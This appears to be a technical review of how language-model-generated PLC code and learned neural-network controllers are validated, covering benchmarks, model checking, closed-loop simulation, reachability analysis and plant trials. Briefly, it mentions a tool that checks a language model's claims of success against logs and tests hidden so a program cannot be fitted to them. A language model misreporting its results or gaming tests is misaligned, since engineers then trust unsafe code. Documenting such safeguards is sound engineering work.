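Real plants are harder to model than one valve. Lee and Bae analyse two water tanks, each with its own PLC. The water levels change continuously, and the controllers exchange messages that can arrive late. Their method describes the levels with equations and skips event orders that lead to the same result. On their benchmarks, it was about ten times faster than SpaceEx, an existing tool for systems that mix programs and physics. Someone still has to write the equations and decide which physical quantities may vary.

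### Tools that generate and check in a loop

Several research tools feed the results of these checks back to the language model, which then revises the program. An early one, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens, combined a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker with better prompts and extra training. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%. The language models it used, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old. According to *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), LLM4PLC also verified only a design for the program, not the code that the language model then wrote.

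Liu and colleagues apply the model checker to the code itself. One language-model agent plans the program, another writes it, and others validate and repair it. On a benchmark of 23 tasks, every program from their best configuration compiled, but only 8 of the 16 for easy tasks and 2 of the 7 for medium tasks passed the property checks. Compilation was therefore a poor guide to whether the code did its job. If the user supplies no properties, a language model writes them too, and they can repeat a misunderstanding in the program. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which the program and its properties contained the same misinterpretation of a sensor.

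Yang and colleagues' AutoPLC focuses on vendors' dialects. It looks up similar programs in a library of 914 examples and checks the generated code with a parser that engineers can adapt to each dialect. Its evaluation relies mainly on how many programs compile and how many errors remain, although five experts also reviewed a sample. Spec2Control generates control logic from written descriptions of whole plants. According to Kim and colleagues, its evaluation covers syntax only partly and reports no program runs.

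SemaPLC, which KUKA has built into its engineering software, adds strict rules for when the work counts as finished. It reviews the specification, compiles the code and runs it with forced inputs. Any edit to the program cancels all earlier verdicts, even for checks that seem unaffected. If the language model shortened the valve program's wait from 3.0 to 2.1 seconds after a successful run, SemaPLC would have to compile and test the program again. It allows two repairs for each check and compares the language model's reports of success with the logs. It also confirms that the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled.

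Invalidating a verdict whenever the code changes prevents the common mistake of testing one version and installing another. But this rule doesn't account for changes in the plant, so a verdict from a warm day stays valid through the winter if nobody edits the program.

Tu and colleagues compared the tools on 117 tasks that each asked for a single program block and on 65 that required code for a section of an existing project. They ran each tool with seven language models and averaged the results.

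| Tool | Single blocks: verified pass | Projects: compiled | Projects: dynamic score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 58.7% | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 81.5% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 71.2% | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 89.4% | 52.2 |

The dynamic score measures how closely a program's outputs match those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC leads on average, but its lead almost disappears with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. With that model, SemaPLC scored 82.1% on single blocks against 79.5% for the best competitor, a difference of three tasks, and 65.4 against 63.6 on the dynamic score. Tu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation, so differences this small may be due to chance. They also developed SemaPLC, and the tools had different limits on how much they could revise their code.

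A separate test with one cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured how much each check contributed. The dynamic score was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 with the specification review, 43.7 with compilation added and 54.1 with test runs added too. Part of this gain came from getting programs to build and run, because a program that doesn't run scores zero. All the checks together used almost four times as much text from the language model as generating the code alone.

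### What the scores count

A program counts as a "verified pass" if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties, a threshold that Tu and colleagues took from Agents4PLC. The tasks have about five properties each on average. A program with four or fewer has to satisfy them all, but a program with five can fail one and still pass. The measure gives every property equal weight, so the one that fails could be the rule that keeps a pump off while a valve is open.

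In another respect, the measure is too strict, because it counts a property as failed when the model checker can't reach a conclusion. In a separate analysis of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, 32 contained the standard timer that the valve program uses. The checker reached no conclusion on any of their 174 properties, mostly because of unsupported constructs and failed translations. The valve program would probably have scored zero for the same reason, whether its wait was right or wrong. The 72.6% figure therefore depends partly on what the checker can handle, and its difficulty with waiting times is a serious gap for industrial control.

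The properties themselves can be wrong. PLC engineers who audited the 117 tasks found defective test oracles, the criteria that decide whether a program passes, in 43 of them (37%), and the team revised 53 tasks before running the comparison. The revisions dealt with wrong constants, duplicates, contradictions and statements that are always true. Scores on the unrepaired tasks would be hard to interpret, because no program can satisfy contradictory properties and any program satisfies one that is always true.

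An example in Dantas and colleagues' paper shows how easily this happens. In a program for two motors, motor A runs first, and after a delay it stops and motor B starts. One property requires that the motors never run together, and the tool proves it. Another requires that B never run without A, and the tool reports a violation, which the paper calls a real safety defect. But a program that satisfied both properties could never run motor B. The checker worked correctly, but the second property is wrong because it forbids the state that the program was meant to reach. The paper's suggested correction would still lead to that state.

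A property can also be true but too weak to rule out a faulty program. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a lamp that should light when one button is pressed and another is not. Their property requires the lamp to be on in that situation but doesn't require it to be off otherwise, so a program that left the lamp on permanently would satisfy it.

A safety score for generated code may not cover how the physical plant behaves. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports that better prompts more than doubled its safety-compliance score across 25 use cases, but its safety checks cover only the program's logic and meaning. The paper leaves timing, communication delays and recovery from physical faults to future hardware-in-the-loop tests.

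Comparing outputs with a reference avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to write down every property. Evidence from factory simulation, a neighbouring field, suggests that it also catches more errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), AI agents built simulations of factories, and 93 of 108 attempts were valid. The other 15 ran but gave wrong answers, and comparison with reference models was the only check that exposed all of them. References can contain errors too, and the agents' work on a welding workshop revealed a mistake in a published model that experts had built.

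SemaPLC's dynamic score uses up to six scenarios per task, including sensor values beyond their limits. It leaves out outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults, so it doesn't show whether a program warns its operators correctly. It also requires each sampled value to match the reference exactly. If the valve's reference program waited three seconds, a generated program that did the same would get full marks, while one that waited five seconds, and so worked in the cold, would lose marks.

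## Does code that passes those checks work when it drives a simulated plant?

A closed-loop test scores a program by what happens to the valve and the pump, so a longer wait that works in the cold would not be penalized for differing from a reference program. PLCWorld, a closed-loop benchmark from October 2026, runs code written by language models against a simulated plant and records whether the plant completed its task and whether anything unsafe happened. None of the five earlier tools that Kim and colleagues reviewed counted safety violations in the plant, and only LLM4PLC assessed whether the task was complete, though only partly.

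### How the program and the plant take turns

PLCWorld alternates between the program and the simulated plant, one scan at a time. Three equations describe scan $t$. The first represents the program:

$$(m_{t+1},\; y_t) = \text{program}(m_t,\; x_t)$$

In each scan, the program runs once, using the sensor inputs $x_t$ and its stored variables $m_t$, such as a timer's count, to produce the outputs $y_t$ and new stored variables. The second equation represents the plant:

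$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; y_t,\; q_t)$$

The plant's state $s_t$ includes details such as how far a gripper has closed and where the workpiece is. The function $f$ advances that state by one scan interval, given the program's outputs and the conditions $q_t$ that the program doesn't control, such as the arrival of a new job. The third equation computes the sensor readings for the new state, which become the program's inputs in the next scan:

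$$x_{t+1} = h(s_{t+1},\; q_{t+1})$$

In PLCWorld, the sensor readings depend on what the program has done. The signal for "workpiece held" comes on only if the program has closed the gripper on a workpiece, whereas a tester who forces inputs by hand can switch it on at any time.

The simulated plant follows rules instead of detailed physics. If the jaws finish closing while the workpiece is within reach, the gripper holds it. Otherwise, the gripper moves away without it.

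### Tasks and conditions

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving devices into position and half about handling materials. Kim and colleagues wrote the tasks using control relations they found in an archive of 2,201 automation project files and in equipment manuals and drawings. They grade difficulty by how much the program has to coordinate. An easy task involves one basic function, such as grasping a workpiece and confirming the grip. A medium task links several functions of one job, and a hard task has independent jobs competing for the same equipment, such as a robot.

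Each program runs under several conditions, an average of just under five per task, which makes 473 pairs of task and condition in total. The plant's starting state, its devices' response times and external inputs such as job requests may change between conditions, while the goal, signals and safety rules stay the same. The language model receives the permitted ranges before it writes the program, but not the specific values used in the test. In one easy task, for example, the specification gives a range of 0.10 to 0.20 seconds for the gripper to close.

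### Success, safety and the execution gap

A case is one program running under one condition. Let $U_e = 1$ if case $e$ succeeds, meaning that the plant reaches its goal before the deadline with all the required events in the right order. A program's own signal that it has finished doesn't count unless the plant agrees. Let $V_e = 1$ if the program breaks a safety rule, for instance by moving a device without the required interlock. The success rate and the safety violation rate are then

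$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_e U_e}{N} \qquad \text{violation rate} = \frac{\sum_e V_e}{N_{\text{run}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of all cases except those lost to faults in the test system, and $N_{\text{run}}$ is the number that actually started running in the plant, the only ones in the second sum. A program that won't run counts as a failure in the success rate but can't count as unsafe.

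The third measure asks how often a program that passed some earlier check $k$ goes on to do badly:

$$\text{ExecutionGap}_k = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_k \cap (\mathcal{F} \cup \mathcal{W})|}{|\mathcal{A}_k|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_k$ is the set of cases whose program passed the check, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failed cases, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of cases with a safety violation. A case that failed and also had a safety violation counts once.

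GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six language models in the study, wrote three programs for each task, which gave 1,419 cases. It succeeded in 82.70% of the easy cases, 25.10% of the hard ones and 62.65% overall, which implies about 84% on the medium tasks. Its success rate therefore showed no visible drop on medium tasks, which link several functions within one job, but fell on hard tasks, in which jobs share equipment. The hard tasks are also bigger. Hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with about nine for easy ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that their results don't isolate the effect of coordination.

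Of GPT-5.5's cases, 1,393 passed the earlier check and ran in the plant. In 873 the program succeeded without breaking a safety rule, and in another 16 it succeeded but broke one. It failed safely in 289 cases and unsafely in 215. The execution gap is therefore

$$\frac{16 + 289 + 215}{1393} = 37.33\%$$

This failure rate is for code that passed a check far weaker than verification. The check confirms that the program has the required structure, declares its inputs and outputs with the right types, doesn't write to its inputs and uses only supported language features. It doesn't include an outside compiler or a model checker.

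### Why a low gap can mislead

The table gives the results for all six models. The safety and pass rates are calculated from the case counts in the paper.

| Model | Task success | Safety violation | Passed the format check | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.65% | 16.6% | 98.2% | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.17% | 14.9% | 82.5% | 30.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.42% | 21.1% | 72.4% | 33.17% |
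| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.19% | 26.3% | 91.5% | 49.50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.27% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 46.86% |
| GPT-4o | 2.18% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 87.67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5 but completes fewer tasks. The format check rejected more than a quarter of Gemini's cases before they reached the plant, and the gap excludes rejected cases. A stricter check can therefore lower the gap without improving any program, provided that it rejects bad programs more often than good ones. It may also reject many good programs. MATIEC, a compiler that Kim and colleagues tried, rejected 31 of their 100 reference programs over type conversions and mixed number types, although the references complete every task. The share of all cases that succeed without a violation is more useful for choosing a model. It is 61.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

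Compiling the programs with a real compiler didn't remove much of the problem either. Of the 469 cases where LLM4PLC's final program compiled, 208 ended in failure or a violation. For AutoPLC, which used the CODESYS compiler, 179 of 452 did.

### Do the generate-and-check workflows help?

Kim and colleagues also tested LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, which feed compiler, model-checker or test results back to the language model. All four used GPT-5.5 and produced one program per task, so the fair comparison is with a single run of GPT-5.5 on its own.

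| Method | Task success | Safety violation | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.10% | 19.2% | 39.22% |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 15.6% | 40.69% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 19.4% | 44.35% |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 19.1% | 45.53% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 18.0% | 48.84% |

None of the four workflows has a smaller gap than the model alone. The differences in task success are within the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so they are not evidence that the workflows do harm. But the extra work did not consistently improve results in the simulated plant. On a sample of 18 tasks, the median number of tokens (word fragments) processed per task was about 11,500 for GPT-5.5 alone, 31,000 for AutoPLC and 524,000 for SemaPLC.

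On their own tasks, Tu and colleagues had found SemaPLC ahead of the other three tools, though only barely with GPT-5.5. SemaPLC's checks run the code on a controller with no plant attached. In PLCWorld, the programs for 89 tasks passed those checks, but 172 of their 414 cases still failed. However, Kim and colleagues tested adapted versions of the tools. For example, they had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its paper, and they ran LLM4PLC without the engineer who would normally give it feedback.

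The model checker's verdicts in Agents4PLC were a poor predictor of whether a program worked on the simulated plant. Programs whose properties it proved succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, and programs it found in violation of a property succeeded in 49 of 53. Neither group broke a safety rule. The groups contain different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the earlier evidence that generated properties are often wrong. The checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and the programs for those tasks succeeded in only 148 of 354 cases, so it mostly failed to reach a verdict on the programs that needed checking.

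### A gripper that lifts too early

Kim and colleagues illustrate the execution gap with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then lifts. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program issues its commands in the right order, so it passes a check of that order.

The published range is 0.10 to 0.20 seconds. If the program waits 0.15 seconds and scans every 10 milliseconds, the lift starts after 15 scans. A gripper that needs 10 scans has the workpiece by then, but one that needs 20 doesn't. The program's outputs are the same in both cases, and only the state of the plant differs. A better program would wait for the sensor that confirms the grip.

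This is the same defect as the three-second wait for the valve, and PLCWorld can catch it because it varies the gripper's closing time. But no gripper in the task takes longer than 0.20 seconds to close, so a program that waited a fixed 0.25 seconds would pass under every condition the benchmark permits and still fail if a worn gripper took 0.30 seconds.

A similar case in robot programming involved a dimension instead of a delay. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), a language model wrote code for a robot that moves boxes with a suction cup. The model reused a release height suited to a 100 mm tall box for a 200 mm tall box. The code was valid and the robot could reach every position, but in the manufacturer's simulator the tool ended up inside the taller box and couldn't release it. The simulator exposed the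 error because the scene included the taller box. Raising the release offset from 40 mm to 140 mm fixed the error.

### A handover that can never finish

The second failure is harder to find with a conventional check. A gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and the input `X22` indicates that the receiver has the workpiece. The program from the Agents4PLC adaptation instead treats `X22` as a sign that the receiver is ready, and waits for it before opening the gripper. But the receiver can't have the workpiece until the gripper opens, so the gripper never opens.

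The properties came from the same language model and contained the same misreading. One made opening the gripper conditional on `X22`, and another required `X22` to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open early in the task. The program satisfied both and passed verification. The model checker had no plant model and could give `X22` any value, so it explored many runs in which the signal came on while the gripper was still closed, which cannot happen in the plant. Even a check that the program can reach its last step would probably have passed, because the checker could switch on the signal.

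In PLCWorld, `X22` stayed off and the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans under each of the task's three conditions. The case counts imply that these three were the only failures among the 40 cases with fully proved properties. None was a safety violation, because a machine that doesn't move can break few safety rules, so success and safety are worth reporting separately.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write tests before any code exists, then hide them while it writes the program. This stops the program from being fitted to the tests, but they point out that both can still contain the same misunderstanding of the specification.

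It is unclear how common such circular waits are. Across all the models and workflows, 3,331 cases passed the format check but failed in the simulation, and in 2,429 of these the plant did not reach a valid completion by its deadline. When Kim and colleagues reran the same programs with twice as much time, only 45 of those 2,429 cases succeeded. So most of the programs were not just slow, but they could have been stuck for many reasons other than a misread sensor.

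### How far to trust the benchmark

A benchmark can contain errors, such as the defective test criteria in Tu and colleagues' tasks. Kim and colleagues had four automation engineers review all the specifications in theirs, which led to revisions in 18. Reference programs then completed all 473 cases without a violation, so every task is possible. To check that the evaluator accepts more than one solution, Kim and colleagues also wrote 72 alternative programs with different strategies, and these succeeded in all 378 of their cases.

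They tested the opposite error with 542 deliberately faulty programs. Under at least one condition, each program triggered the rule it was meant to break. In 16 of the 739 runs, however, the fault didn't show because the condition didn't bring it out. Testing each task under a single condition could therefore have missed some of these faults.

Finally, they ran 1,205 generated programs on a second, independent system for executing Structured Text. The verdicts on success and safety agreed in all 5,570 cases. This is strong evidence that PLCWorld executes the code correctly, at least for programs that both systems accept. The comparison doesn't test the plant model, because both systems used the same one.

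The plant model is the weakest part of the evidence. It leaves out contact forces and deformation, so a workpiece can't slip in the jaws or bend. Kim and colleagues haven't compared its response times with measurements from physical equipment. The source files behind the tasks are confidential, so outsiders can't check how typical the tasks are. All the test conditions lie within ranges given to the language model before it wrote the program, so PLCWorld tests only whether the program copes with variation described in advance. The cold oil in the valve example would be in the test only if someone had written it into the specification.

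A high success rate in simulation could be too optimistic, because real equipment would add problems that the simulation omits. But a commissioning engineer would notice a gripper that never opens and correct the program, which the benchmark doesn't allow, so the rate could also be too low. The results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Other benchmarks and real machines

Nobody appears to have replicated PLCWorld yet. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for physical equipment, repeats PLCWorld's results without rerunning the experiment.

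The closest independent evidence comes from CycleBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues with 301 tasks but no simulated plant. It feeds the same inputs to a generated program and a hidden reference program, and compares their outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four methods, 83.99% of the programs compiled and 72.07% matched the reference at every scan. Of 157 programs that behaved incorrectly, 98 had the right outputs at the last scan, so a test that checked only that scan would have passed them.

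CycleBench also supports the finding that the existing workflows add little. Agents4PLC beat direct generation by 1.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. LLM4PLC did about as well as direct generation, and AutoPLC did worse. But Chen and colleagues left out the formal checks, so they didn't test the full tools. GPT-5.5 on its own passed 84.39% of CycleBench's tasks, against 62.65% of the cases in PLCWorld. Part of that difference may come from the plant, but the tasks are too different to tell how much.

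Generated code can also be tested against recordings from real equipment. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct Structured Text from a log of a controller's inputs and outputs, then replays the recorded inputs to check whether the new program gives the same outputs. On data from HAI, an industrial testbed with a boiler, a turbine and water treatment, the recovered control laws reached an $R^2$ of 0.995 and 0.997, which means they reproduced almost all the variation in the recorded output. But this test is open-loop, meaning the new program can't change the readings it receives, so good results can mislead. Li and colleagues report that a controller for robotic endoscopy looked sound on replayed data, but all 16 attempts at a physical insertion ended in an emergency stop.

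Closed-loop tests of generated PLC code on real machines are still demonstrations. LLM4PLC included one with a material-handling set-up. More recently, *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) tested generated Structured Text on a sorting machine at a Fraunhofer research site in Germany. The machine recognises chrome, red and black discs by the light they reflect, and a pneumatic cylinder pushes the chrome and red ones off a conveyor belt into boxes. An engineer asked for a sequence of discs, compiled the code and confirmed its transfer to the controller, and the machine ran it.

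The language model couldn't write this program from the list of signals alone. Kersting and Benndorf also had to explain where the disc magazines were, what it meant when their sensors switched on and which way the belt moved. The handover program got this kind of fact wrong, even though its specification stated what `X22` meant.

They give no success rate and report no trials with different lighting or air pressure, either of which could affect such a machine. They say that judging whether the code works correctly requires hardware-in-the-loop tests or expert review, and they plan a quantitative evaluation across several industrial-size plants.

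## How are controllers that are trained neural networks validated?

When the handover program in PLCWorld got stuck, an engineer could find the cause by reading the line that waits for `X22`. With a trained neural network, the engineer would have only weights to read, so developers of learned controllers rely on calculations that bound what the controller and the plant can do together, and on automated searches for runs that fail. A few companies have also tried learned controllers on working plants, with the plants' ordinary protection still in place.

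### Why reading the weights doesn't help

A neural network contains something like branches. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output $\max(0, z)$, so each unit passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. The whole network is a linear formula until a unit switches between the two, and then a different formula applies. A small controller with ten inputs and 64 hidden units can have up to about 184 billion such formulas. An engineer could print any of them, but the point where one starts to apply depends on a weighted sum of all ten inputs, so it rarely matches a named condition such as "oil colder than 0 °C".

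A reviewer can still read the simulator's code, the scoring rule and the list of conditions that the developers varied in training, and might find that the oil temperature never changed.

Some tools analyse the neural network by itself and prove a limit on its output over a range of inputs, for example that a valve command never exceeds 80%. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this separately from analysing the network together with a model of the plant, where the requirement concerns the state of the plant. A proof about the command alone doesn't show that the plant is safe.

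### Bounding every state the plant can reach

For each time step, reachability analysis calculates a range that contains every state the plant could be in. If none of these ranges touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every starting state and disturbance that the analysis included.

Take the water tank again, with a target level of 60% and a safety function that trips at 90%. Let $x$ be the level above the target, in percentage points. A second pipe adds between 0 and 2 points of water every minute, and a small network decides how much to drain. It has two hidden units:

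$$u(x) = -0.5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, x - 10)$$

The network drains half of the excess each minute, up to a maximum of 5 points. The level after one minute is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u(x_t) + w_t, \qquad 0 \le w_t \le 2$$

where $w_t$ is the water from the second pipe. Suppose the level starts anywhere between 64% and 68%, so $x_0$ lies between 4 and 8. The unsafe set is $x \ge 30$.

The tool first calculates that the network's output $u$ lies between −4 and −2 for $x$ between 4 and 8. It then puts the extremes into the plant equation. The lowest possible result is $4 - 4 + 0 = 0$ and the highest is $8 - 2 + 2 = 8$, so $x_1$ lies between 0 and 8. This range doesn't overlap the unsafe set. The tool uses it as the starting range for the second minute and repeats the calculation.

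The range is correct but too wide. The network drains half the excess, so the true result is $0.5\,x_0 + w_0$, which lies between 2 and 6. The rough calculation combined the highest level with the weakest draining, although the network drains most when the level is highest. This error grows with each step, and the upper bound rises to 10 after two minutes, 12 after three and 30 after twelve. At that point the tool can't rule out a trip, even though the real level never rises above 68%.

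One remedy is to carry formulas from step to step instead of ranges. If the tool keeps the network's output as $-0.5x$, it gets the exact range of 2 to 6 after one minute and 1 to 5 after two. In this example, it can also prove that the system stays safe indefinitely, because any level between 60% and 68% leads to a level between 60% and 66%.

Another way to tighten the bound is to split the starting range. The rough calculation gives 1 to 6 for $x_0$ between 4 and 6, and 2 to 7 for $x_0$ between 6 and 8. Together they cover 1 to 7, which is tighter than the 0 to 8 found without splitting. More splits bring the bound closer to the true range but take more time to compute.

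Real controllers and plants are more complicated, but the procedure is the same. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe such systems with the equation

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \varepsilon_t\big)\,\delta, \qquad \varepsilon_t \in E$$

Here $x_t$ can be a list of many quantities, $F$ describes how the plant changes without control, $B$ describes how the commands act on it, and $\delta$ is the length of a step. The set $E$ contains the disturbances that the analysis allows. The requirements are usually that the plant must reach a goal and avoid the unsafe states on the way.

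Their tool, CLIPPER, uses both remedies. It encloses each nonlinear part of the network and the physics between straight lines, which it can pass from step to step as formulas. For a rectified linear unit whose input $z$ could be anywhere from −2 to 2, the upper line is $0.5z + 1$, which is too high by 1 at $z = 0$. Splitting the range at zero makes the unit a straight line on each side and removes the error. CLIPPER can also split the range of a plant state partway through a run. It chooses the splits that it estimates will tighten the final bound the most.

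A successful proof covers infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the system may still be safe if the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges contain states that the plant can never reach. The engineer can then use more computing time to tighten the bounds or look for an actual failure.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a run that breaks a requirement. The search works better with a number than with a pass or fail, so engineers turn the requirement into a robustness score. The score is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For a tank that must stay below 90% for half an hour, the score is

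$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 30} (30 - x_t)$$

The score for each run is the smallest distance to the trip level at any point in the run. An optimiser picks a starting level and an inflow for each minute, runs the simulator and reads the score. It then tries new values that seem likely to lower the score, and stops when the score turns negative or its budget runs out.

For example, suppose the tank starts at 68% and the inflow is the same every minute. An inflow of 2 points gives a score of 22, and an inflow of 5 gives just over 20. At 5.5 the score falls to 5.75, and at 6 it is −9, which means the tank has tripped. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for the first three inflows. The optimiser can use the falling score to find that higher inflows bring the tank closer to a trip, provided that someone has allowed it to try them.

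Engineers score longer requirements by combining the scores of their parts. If two parts must both be true, the combined score is the lower of the two, and if either is enough, it is the higher. If something only has to happen at some point in the run, its score is the highest score reached during the run. These rules can compare quantities in different units, such as a level in percent and a pressure in bar, so someone has to choose a scale for each. A poor choice can make the optimiser work on one requirement and neglect the other.

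On-off signals give the optimiser no direction to search in, because a score based on one has only two values. For example, if a pump must not run while a valve is open, a score based on the "valve closed" switch shows only whether the rule was broken. A score based on how far the valve still has to travel when the pump starts would fall steadily as colder oil slowed the valve.

The optimiser needs only inputs and scores, not the equations of the network or the plant. It can therefore work with a commercial simulator, or with a real controller on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, even if the network is too large for reachability analysis. Testing can be slow, since a real-time bench can run only 48 half-hour scenarios a day.

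If the search finds a failure, the engineer can replay that run, which is strong evidence of a fault if the simulator is accurate. A search that finds no failure does not rule one out, because the optimiser could, in a limited number of runs, miss a failure that occurs only in a very narrow range of conditions.

Sampling runs to look for counterexamples complements trying to prove that a controller meets its requirements. Akinwande and colleagues sampled runs of their 12 benchmark problems and marked four as having requirements that don't hold. No tool could have proved those requirements, however long it ran.

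### Conditions outside the disturbance set

The proof for the tank assumed that the second pipe adds no more than 2 points a minute. Suppose a valve on that pipe sticks open and the inflow rises to 6 points a minute, when the network can drain at most 5. From 68%, the level rises to 70% in the first minute and then by one point a minute, and the tank trips after 21 minutes. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to this case. A falsification search with the same limit would also have missed the failure, because it could not have tested an inflow of 6.

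The result depends on the range the engineer enters, as it did with the valve's closing time in the model checker. Any steady inflow up to 5 is safe from these starting levels, and anything above 5 eventually causes a trip.

Other conditions don't appear in the equations. The tank model uses $x$ both for the true level and for the sensor reading, so it can't represent a faulty sensor. If the sensor read 30 points too low, the network would receive a reading below the target and drain nothing. With an inflow of 2 points a minute, the tank would go from 68% to 90% in 11 minutes. To cover this case, the engineer has to add a variable for the sensor error and decide how large it can be.

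Developers often vary the simulated conditions during training so that a controller depends less on any one simulator setting. If they reuse those conditions as the disturbance set for the proof, any condition they left out of training is also missing from the proof, just as the valve's specification and simulation had the same omissions.

### How large a system can the tools handle?

Tools that check neural networks in isolation compete every year in VNN-COMP, on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The leading methods run on graphics processors and can handle large networks.

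Verifying the controller together with the plant is much harder, because the tool has to propagate its bounds through the physics at every step. ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify systems with continuous physics, has a category for neural-network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on 12 problems from its 2025 edition. The problems have 2 to 12 state variables and last 10 to 50 steps. The table shows how long the two tools that solved the most problems took on six of the eight problems whose requirements hold.

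| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight problems. None of the six tools could prove the quadrotor or spacecraft problems. The spacecraft has only four state variables, so size isn't the only obstacle. Progress has been quick, though. An older tool, OVERTVerify, took about four and a half hours on the unicycle problem.

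Akinwande and colleagues, who developed CLIPPER, converted the competition's continuous-time problems to fixed time steps and adapted two of the competing tools to match, so these are not official competition results. A proof for fixed steps doesn't cover what the plant does between steps, and most of these proofs cover no more than 50 steps.

Detailed models of industrial plants have far more state variables than any of the 12 problems. A distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, may have dozens of trays, and a detailed model needs at least one state variable for each. To validate a controller for such a column, engineers have to rely on simulation, searches for failures and supervised trials, or prove properties of a much simpler model.

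### Trials on real equipment

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes one of the best-known early trials, in which the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL used a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds extremely hot gas in a magnetic field. They trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to raise a score. It then worked on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller started each experiment and then handed over to the network. The experiments lasted no more than a few seconds, so they are good evidence that a learned controller can transfer from a simulator to a fast and difficult process, but not that it can cope with wear or changing seasons.

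A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, provides a much longer record. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) to control a distillation column that produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves by hand because sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow upset the existing automatic controls. Yokogawa doesn't describe FKDPP as a neural network, and "kernel" usually refers to a different way of representing a learned function. The trial is still relevant because the control rule came from training rather than being written by hand.

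Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies introduced the controller. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller on it. They then checked its decisions against live data and past operating records, including records of periods when problems occurred, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. At one stage the operators entered its valve settings by hand, according to Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*. The controller operated the valves directly only after these steps. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and the companies prepared a plan in case the AI system malfunctioned.

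The controller ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the product met its specifications and that "basically, no human intervention was required". But in the case study, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but the calls suggest that the reasons for its actions weren't obvious to the operators.

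After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control remained stable through summer and winter, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. The later case study describes the system as a routine part of operations. The system keeps the liquid level within about 5% of the target, and the staff hope to reach 2%.

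For temperature, this is much better evidence than a bench test at 20 °C, because the controller ran on the real plant in every season. The evidence is weaker for other conditions. All of it comes from the seller and its customer, and they don't report whether a sensor failed or a valve stuck during the trial, or how often the interlocks had to act. Their check against past problems used recorded data, so it was open-loop. One year without a failure is also statistically compatible with a rate of up to three failures a year.

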